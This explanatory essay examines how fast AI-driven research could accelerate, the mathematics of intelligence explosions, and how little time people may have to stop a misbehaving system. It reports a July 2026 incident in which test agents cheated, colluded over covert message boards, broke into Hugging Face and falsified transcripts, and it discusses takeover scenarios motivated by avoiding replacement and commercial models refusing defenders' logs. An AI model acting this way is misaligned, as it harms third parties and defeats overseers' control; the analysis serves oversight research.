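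Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's work in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar increase in speed and a bigger increase in staff, so anyone who thinks only the first step matters a lot should have a reason. Greenblatt's best guess for the second step is a factor of 20.

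One possible reason is that companies have adjusted to their present mix of people and chips. If a farm has the right amount of water for its land, taking away most of the water ruins the crop, but adding a hundred times more hardly helps. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI companies are so closely adjusted to their present mix, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

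A commenter answers that this growth didn't happen all at once, so researchers had time to adapt. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for every researcher, and its methods would not suit that many chips. It couldn't finish a normal large training run in its one week. The commenter thinks the fair comparison is with a company that had always worked under these conditions and might have developed highly parallel training and automated its experiments years earlier. The commenter can't guess how fast that company would be, and so gets no useful intuition from the example.

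Others object that the bottleneck is experiments on near-frontier models. They argue that tests on models the size of GPT-2 could hardly have led anyone to reasoning models or tool use, because such small models can't learn these skills. The replies are that many older ideas, including the transformer itself, still work at today's scale, and that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to its size. By one estimate, the company would then train its final model with about 1,000 times less computing, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. If research became 20 times faster, the company could make that up in a few months.

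The thought experiment gives reason to doubt confident claims that faster researchers would achieve little. But it offers weak support for any particular estimate, because all the estimates are guesses about companies that have never existed. Much of the disagreement is about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. AI companies could test this directly by checking how often ideas that worked at one size still worked at a hundred times that size.

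### Faster researchers or more of them

A company could have ten researchers, or one who is just as good but thinks ten times as fast. Either way, it gets the same amount of thinking per day. If only thinking takes time, the fast researcher can do anything the ten could by taking their projects in turn. But the ten can't always match the fast researcher, because they can't start the second step of an argument before somebody has finished the first.

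Suppose a project has ten rounds, each building on the last and requiring ten days of thinking and two days of experiments. One ordinary researcher needs 120 days. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast needs one day of thinking and two of experiments per round, so the project takes 30 days. If ten ordinary researchers can divide only half the thinking among themselves, each round takes 5 + 0.5 + 2 = 7.5 days, and the project takes 75 days.

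Ten researchers may also duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent λ, so that n times as much parallel research makes progress n^λ times as fast. Ten times as many researchers make progress about five times as fast if λ = 0.7, but only about twice as fast if λ = 0.3. Greenblatt and Lifland use about 0.7 for going from 800 to 4,000 researchers and about 0.3 for going from 4,000 to 200,000.

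At Xiaomi's triple price per token, a copy that writes constantly at ten times the ordinary speed costs 30 times as much per hour. The same money would pay for 30 ordinary copies, which together would make progress 10.8 times as fast as one ordinary copy if λ is 0.7, and 2.8 times as fast if it is 0.3. A fast copy that rarely has to wait is therefore about as good a purchase in the first case and a much better one in the second.

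Forethought points out that a company could use extra computing power to double each AI researcher's thinking time instead of doubling the number of researchers. This works only until the researchers reach the highest output speed the hardware allows, after which extra chips can only run more copies.

The advantage of speed also shrinks when experiments take up most of the time. If each round in the example needed two days of thinking and ten of experiments, the fast researcher would finish in 102 days instead of 120. Ten researchers with enough chips could test ten approaches in the first round, and might find one that a single researcher wouldn't have reached until the fifth. The fast researcher could launch the same ten tests, since planning them would take only two days. If the chips can run only one test at a time, both companies have to wait, and the one that learns more from each test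 will finish first.

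## What the delays mean for the speed of takeoff

Once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, a delay in one round of research holds up every later round. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on how much each round improves AI, how long it takes, and whether later rounds get shorter.

### The standard growth equation

Most mathematical models of this feedback start from a simple equation:

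dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

With r above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Suppose r = 2, k = 1 per year and A starts at 1. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t), with t in years. The first doubling takes six months, the next three months, and the one after that six weeks. Infinitely many doublings fit into one year, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. For any r above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, and A reaches infinity at

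t* = A₀^(1−r) / ((r − 1)k)

where A₀ is the starting value. Mathematicians call this a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to get there. The equation may still fit well over a huge range of capability before some limit takes over.

The usual way to estimate r comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how ideas accumulate. The model has two opposing exponents: λ, from the previous section, describes how much extra researchers help when they partly duplicate one another's work, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If A measures how efficiently AI software uses its chips, doubling A also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Together, these give r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates towards infinity if λ is larger than β, and slows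 to less than exponential if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI became slightly better the moment it found a slightly better training method. But somebody has to build the improvement into a system before the system can use it. Ord calls the time it takes to find an improvement and build it in the generation time, and shows that including it changes the mathematics substantially.

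Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A, the discrete version of the example above. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds of fixed length fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity at the end of the first year.

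A singularity therefore needs the rounds themselves to shrink. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem is

A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if Σ Tₙ converges and Σ ΔAₙ diverges to +∞

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement to fit into a finite time, and the improvements to add up to more than any finite amount. Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If round n takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each round adds. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and a singularity follows even if round n adds only 1/n.

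A process with a singularity isn't necessarily faster than one without, over any period that people care about. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, the rounds add up to about 101 years, so the process takes about a century to reach infinity. If round n takes 1/n years and each round doubles A, there is never a singularity, but A doubles a hundred times in a little over five years.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

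In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This assumes that each round consists entirely of thinking, which speeds up with the computers. Now suppose that building and installing the new hardware takes at least a month in each round.

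| Round | Length without a floor | Length with a floor | Time elapsed with a floor | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 2 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months | 42 months | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months | 45 months | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 32 |
| 6 | 0.75 months | 1 month | 47.5 months | 64 |
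| 7 | 0.375 months | 1 month | 48.5 months | 128 |
| 18 | 8 minutes | 1 month | 59.5 months | 262,144 |

Without the floor, computing speed reaches infinity at the end of year four. With it, computers are 64 times as fast by then as they were at the start. Growth is faster than exponential until that date, because the doubling time falls from two years to a month. After that, growth is exponential, at 4,096-fold per year.

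Growth can stay faster than exponential even after the rounds stop shrinking, if each round multiplies speed by more than the last. Suppose each round takes a month, and the first doubles speed, the second triples it, the third quadruples it, and so on. After 12 rounds, speed is about 6.2 billion times its starting level, compared with 4,096 times if every round had doubled it. Speed would still be finite at every point in time, so this would not be a singularity.

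The minimum length of a round matters a great deal. If it were one year, computers would be only 16 times as fast after five years, compared with 262,144 times as fast if it were one month.

Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on how short the rounds of research can get, and describes a takeoff with four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, the rounds shorten and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach the floor, growth is exponential again but much steeper, and it then levels off as AI approaches some limit. The available data or the kind of neural network, for example, could set that limit well below perfect intelligence. Even if the shape of the curve didn't change, a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

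### Slow rounds and fast rounds

AI can improve AI in several ways, and their generation times differ greatly. New chip-making equipment is the slowest. Ord estimates that a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. A new chip for existing factories is quicker, but a company still has to design it, test it, and wait months for the factory to make it. Better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, also takes months per round, for the reasons in the previous section.

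Fine-tuning an existing model is much faster than training a new one, since it starts from weights that already work. Improving the software around the model, such as its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Faster thinking shortens these software rounds most. At 750 tokens per second instead of 54, an agent could write a new tool in seconds instead of minutes. The same speedup would barely shorten a round that includes a three-month training run.

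An AI that redesigned its own tools every few seconds would have a very short generation time, but Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Loops this fast improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. They could still matter a lot between training runs, because better tools may help researchers design the next run.

Companies can also overlap slow rounds by working on the next model while the current one trains, so they find more improvements per year. But they still can't use a model until it finishes training, so the shortest time from one generation of AI researchers to the next stays the same.

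### Does retraining block an explosion?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 Forethought paper that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. One objection is that each new generation of AI needs months of training. Davidson examined this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note that he describes as rough.

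He measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. His median estimate is five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or more than ten. In the growth equation, five corresponds to r = 1.2.

To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also train models in half the time. It can do this by using a twofold gain in training efficiency to produce an equally capable model sooner, instead of a better model in the same time. That raises the number of doublings needed from five to six, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

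If the pace doubles after every N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the last, and infinitely many of them together take 1/(1 − 2^(−1/N)) times as long as the first. This multiple is 7.7 for N = 5 and 9.2 for N = 6, so if retraining raises N from 5 to 6, the total time increases by 19%, in line with Davidson's figure of about 20%. Retraining slows more explosive scenarios proportionally more. In an extreme case where N would otherwise be 1, retraining raises it to 2 and the total takes 71% longer.

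Davidson's spreadsheet models give much larger delays. The models start when AI has just fully automated AI research and software efficiency is doubling about once a month, which he puts at roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. The table gives the number of months until capability reaches infinity in the models.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
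|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The difference comes from the starting point. In the spreadsheets, full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In the simpler calculation, companies have been shortening their runs as progress sped up, so retraining is already less of an obstacle. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if runs still take about three months when it begins, but much more plausible if they take one month or less.

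His calculations can reach infinity because they set no minimum training time. With a minimum, the need to retrain would rule out a singularity, but growth could still be very fast for a period. The calculations also leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools and faster inference, which could make progress in the early months faster than the table shows.

### What the scenarios assumed

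In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a faster takeoff. In early 2026, its fictional leading company makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. The multiple rises to 3 in January 2027 and 50 that September, when the company runs 300,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people. *AI 2027* assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps them from speeding up progress even more.

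METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the closest measurement. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, reviewed computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

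A doubling of overall progress isn't directly comparable to the multiples in *AI 2027*, which cover only algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how to convert between them. Overall progress also depends on companies using more computing in training, which AI assistance hasn't sped up. If algorithms and computing used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms contributed two thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. *AI 2027* reaches a multiple of 3 in January 2027, so METR's central estimate would put Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also puts the finding several months ahead of it.

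Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. She assumes that thinking and experiments matter equally and substitute for each other moderately well (σ = 1 in the previous section), so progress rises with the square root of the amount of thinking. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much thinking, which she raises to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If experiments are a tighter bottleneck, the same progress would need a larger increase in thinking.

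Some calculations are more cautious. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from this figure only that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than its earlier model had, largely because it projected less speed-up from AI before that point. In February 2026, Kwa reduced the new model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Both models predate METR's finding. Cotra says simply extrapolating the acceleration now points to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than the *AI 2027* team and most other outside researchers have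 projected.

The generation time is a reason for caution about that extrapolation. If a new pretrained model takes three or four months to produce, only three or four generations fit into a year. Superintelligence by late 2027 would then require very large gains from each generation, much shorter training runs, or a lot of progress from loops that don't need a new pretrained model.

### The case against a fast takeoff

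The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback would be strong enough in the first place. He disputes Bostrom's suggestion that "recalcitrance", the resistance of an AI to further improvement, might fall quickly as the AI gets more powerful. Bostrom supported this with past progress in hardware and software, as if machine intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that computing power has grown that fast but intelligence hasn't. He argues that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

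Chip research supports him. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Solomonoff's example leaves out this growing difficulty. If each doubling of speed needs twice as much thinking as the last, and researchers think twice as fast each time, every doubling still takes two years and computing speed grows exponentially at a steady rate.

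Evidence about intelligence is harder to interpret, because the shape of a curve depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system, while computing power has grown exponentially, which looks like diminishing returns. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

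The choice of measure can also make a harmless trend look explosive. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake goes to infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks, even though its success rate has only reached 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An AI could reach an infinite time horizon on routine computer work and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

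Early acceleration is also an unreliable sign of what comes next. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued it would never reach infinity. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on all the later rounds, so no measurement over a limited period can establish it. For the same reason, a disappointing year wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff later.

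### Whether progress is already speeding up

By some measures, AI progress had already sped up before AI systems did much AI research. Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks. Its frontier has risen 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of the four metrics it examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, so the acceleration may reflect what companies chose to train for.

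That history suggests another explanation, available to sceptics, for METR's result at Anthropic. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the frontier should now be advancing about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic's models could therefore have sped up because the company began large-scale reasoning training, a little over a year after OpenAI did.

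METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check its reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. It concedes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when nostalgebraist's explanation would apply most directly.

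*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a more detailed record from OpenAI, the company's pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of a base model's perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

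In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that this jump can be explained without AIs helping with the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its accumulated ideas and computing power in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. If so, each round still took months, and loss fell faster mostly because each round added more.

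Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This also fits this account, since it means a long pause preceded the jump. But he doubts Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. AI could also have sped up the recovery from the pause, and the loss figures alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

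Loss is an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Reasoning models made rapid progress from 2023 to 2025, while loss hardly fell. Loss has fallen recently, but two broad capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without an equal gain in what it achieves over a long chain of tokens.

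Google DeepMind gave the least dramatic account, reporting in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its newest model, described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing and organizational investment.

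A month later, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements may be compatible. AI could have contributed more each month to progress that would otherwise have slowed, or the situation could have changed after the October report's data were collected. More frequent releases also don't prove that the full cycle is shorter, since a company can release several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model.

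Capability scores and release dates don't show how long each cycle takes, because capabilities can rise faster through either shorter cycles or larger gains per cycle. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, with separate figures for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

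## How much time people have to intervene

Months may pass between one generation of AI and the next, but people may have only minutes to stop a system that is already doing harm. The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of a harmful course of action and the point at which nobody can stop it any longer. If W is the length of the window, people can stop the harm only if

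T(noticing) + T(understanding) + T(deciding) + T(acting) < W

Noticing a problem takes until someone reads a warning about it. That person then has to work out whether it is a false alarm, a fault or an attack. Deciding what to do includes finding someone with the authority to shut the system down. Acting includes checking that no copy is still running.

The window for intervening opens when a sign of trouble becomes detectable, even if nobody notices it. If a warning sits unread for an hour, people have an hour less to respond. The end is often less clear. A system that is losing money or copying private files does more damage every minute, so a late response may still prevent some of the harm.

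### What fits into ten minutes

Suppose an engineer shuts a model down ten minutes after an alert, which would be quick. At about 54 tokens per second, a single stream of GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 32,000 tokens in that time, or half the length of *The Great Gatsby*. At 750 tokens per second, it writes 450,000, or seven times the length of the novel.

A person reading 250 words per minute would need more than 22 hours to read 450,000 tokens, which Sol could read in about ten seconds. A second model can therefore easily keep up with the first, although someone still has to decide how much to trust the second model's alerts.

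How much the system can do in a given time depends on how long it waits for results as well as how many tokens it generates. In the program repair example from the first section, the model could complete 10 rounds in ten minutes, and a model a thousand times faster would complete only 12, because the tests took 48 seconds each round. If the tests took 3 seconds, the ordinary model would complete 40 rounds and the faster one about 199. Faster output therefore shortens the window for intervention most when the system acts on something that responds quickly, as computer networks and financial markets usually do.

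### Two trading failures

Trading programs were outpacing their operators long before language models existed, and regulators have reconstructed two of the failures in detail.

On May 6, 2010, a fund manager's program started selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index at 2:32 p.m. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 of them, worth about $1.9 billion, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash*. Prices fell rapidly, and by 2:45:28 buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

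CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing fits. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices stabilized after the pause and then began to recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. The pause didn't protect individual stocks, which ran short of buyers at about the same time, and exchanges later canceled nearly 21,000 trades as errors, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

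Nobody could have worked out the cause of the crash in five seconds. The exchange had decided in advance what would trigger a pause, so trading could stop before anyone understood the crash or decided how to respond. After the crash, regulators approved a similar rule for individual stocks. It halts trading in a stock for five minutes if the price moves by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short if major news were driving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

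The brokerage firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop on the system that failed on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician updated seven of eight servers and missed the last, which still held a defective program the firm had stopped using years earlier. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., that program began sending orders without counting how many it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 per second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million.

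The first warning had come at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails that named the old program. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. If someone had acted on them, the firm might have fixed the server before it lost anything.

Senior staff noticed the unusual positions as soon as the market opened, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and deciding what to do. Its monitoring software didn't display the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Engineers looked for the fault while orders kept going out, and they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old program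 on those servers too and made the problem worse.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, so an automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

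These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. Neither trading program could change its approach when someone tried to stop it, but an AI agent can. All the trades also went through exchanges, which could pause the market and cancel some trades afterwards. An AI agent's actions don't all pass through one place where they could be paused, and some, such as stealing a file, can't be reversed. The five-second pause in 2010 helped because it gave other traders time to react, and they had a reason to buy. An AI agent paused for five seconds would probably just resume what it was doing.

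A trading limit is also much easier to define than a rule that separates harmful sequences of tool calls from harmless ones. An automatic stop that goes off too often interrupts useful work and gives staff a reason to disable it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that included some impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

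*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The timeline below combines the investigation's findings with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

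| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| May 26 | Agents get unauthorized internet access, and at around this time an OpenAI team notices such access and activity on a message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff trace it to agents in a test but advise that the test needn't stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashes a shared server, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases their messages, and resumes testing |
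| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 12 | Most of the agents stop at around 01:30 UTC |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
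| July 20–21 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and makes the link public |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the family of models responsible |

How long people had to intervene depends on which event counts as the first warning sign. The attack began 46 days after May 26, two weeks after the June alert, and about two and a half days after agents set up the July message board. The May events are easier to recognize as warnings in hindsight, because they happened in other runs, before anyone had attacked Hugging Face's servers. The failure to prevent the attack after the June alert is harder to excuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that responders had already traced the activity to agents that were using a message board to move through the network.

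The agents moved fast by human standards, going from running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A response within ten minutes could still have stopped them early on, but OpenAI didn't get the alert that led to its investigation until eight days after the first break-in.

As far as the published accounts show, nobody at OpenAI deliberately stopped the attack while it was under way. Wijk and colleagues don't know why most of the agents stopped on July 12. An outside process probably shut them down, since so many stopped at once, but OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack.

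Hugging Face did respond deliberately. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses language models to sort security alerts found the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack logs. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company switched to an open model on its own computers.

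It isn't clear how long Hugging Face took to respond. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on about Saturday, July 11, but Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

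OpenAI has monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also isn't enough if the person who receives it lets the test continue, as happened in June.

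To deal with that problem, a new OpenAI rule requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the June test, which continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it, would have stopped unless someone could give a good reason to continue. Half an hour is still a long time for fast agents, since one stream writing 750 tokens per second can produce 1.35 million tokens in that time. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

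### Catching a system before it has a plan

The incident also bears on the more hopeful argument that people can notice what a newly deployed AI is doing and switch it off while it is still working out a plan. The AI doesn't know the details of its situation, so it has to read, reason and try things out before it can have a complete plan.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that a system starts from nothing, since the system may have learned a general approach in training. The internal model behind most of the July attack had trained while agents were using the earlier message board and had unauthorized internet access. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common during one of its training runs. When testing resumed in July, the old messages were gone, but agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first recorded run. They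 had probably kept the habit of looking for such a channel, even though nobody had given them a plan for using this one.

A new system can also take over the work of an earlier one. About ten hours after the July message board appeared, the agent that had started it gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. On July 19, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. Reading such notes takes seconds, so the hours or days that went into them don't delay the new system.

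An AI system may not need much of a plan to cause harm. When the July agents set up their message board, they were asking one another for help with their test, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of later attempts to cheat. Many of them already had a way to get full marks but wrongly assumed that an automated grader would check how they had found the answers, and they hoped that breaking into Hugging Face would help them fool it. One agent hesitated because it recognized that the attack was unauthorized, but it went ahead after another agent told it to and gave it a six-minute deadline. People could have caught these agents before they had a coherent plan and still have been too late to prevent harm.

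A more capable system might instead form a plan and wait. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an advanced AI with hostile aims could spend years making itself useful while people come to depend on it for power, finance and health care. Decades might pass between its deployment and its first openly hostile act, but if it gave no detectable sign before then, people could still have very little time to intervene.

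*A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* argues that an AI that expects its developer to retrain or replace it might act early, even with little chance of success, because a later model may not share its goals. But it has more reason to wait if it expects its successors to produce a future it would value. Yampolskiy's scenario is therefore more plausible if an AI can stay in service for decades or pass its goals on to later models. Developers now replace models within months, so a plan that takes decades would have to survive many replacements.

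The hopeful argument also has strengths. Before a system can act on a general approach, it needs current facts, such as which servers exist, who has access, and whether the operators are watching. Getting these facts usually takes tool calls, which operators can log. The July agents made many attempts over two and a half days before they got into Hugging Face's systems, far longer than the few minutes a fast model might need to write out a long plan.

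Long operations also leave traces. Investigators reconstructed much of the attack from the 70,000 messages and files, and Hugging Face had its own logs. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Models that do more of their reasoning without readable text would also leave less for a monitor to check.

Early attempts may fail visibly, which gives developers a chance to improve their defenses before a more capable system tries. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in late August. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get. But a visible failure helps only if somebody acts on it, and both Knight Capital and OpenAI had warnings and didn't stop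 in time.

People can't count on a safe period while a new system decides what to do. It needs time to learn about its surroundings, but it may already have a strategy when it starts, and it can do damage while it is still working out the rest of its plan. Its activity may first become visible while it is gathering information, so monitoring has to be in place from the first run.

### Weeks before release

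People have much more time to intervene before a model's release than during an attack. Before release, they can run the same test scenario thousands of times, read the transcripts, and delay the launch if they find a problem. A thirty-day testing period would be 4,320 times as long as the ten-minute response in the earlier example.

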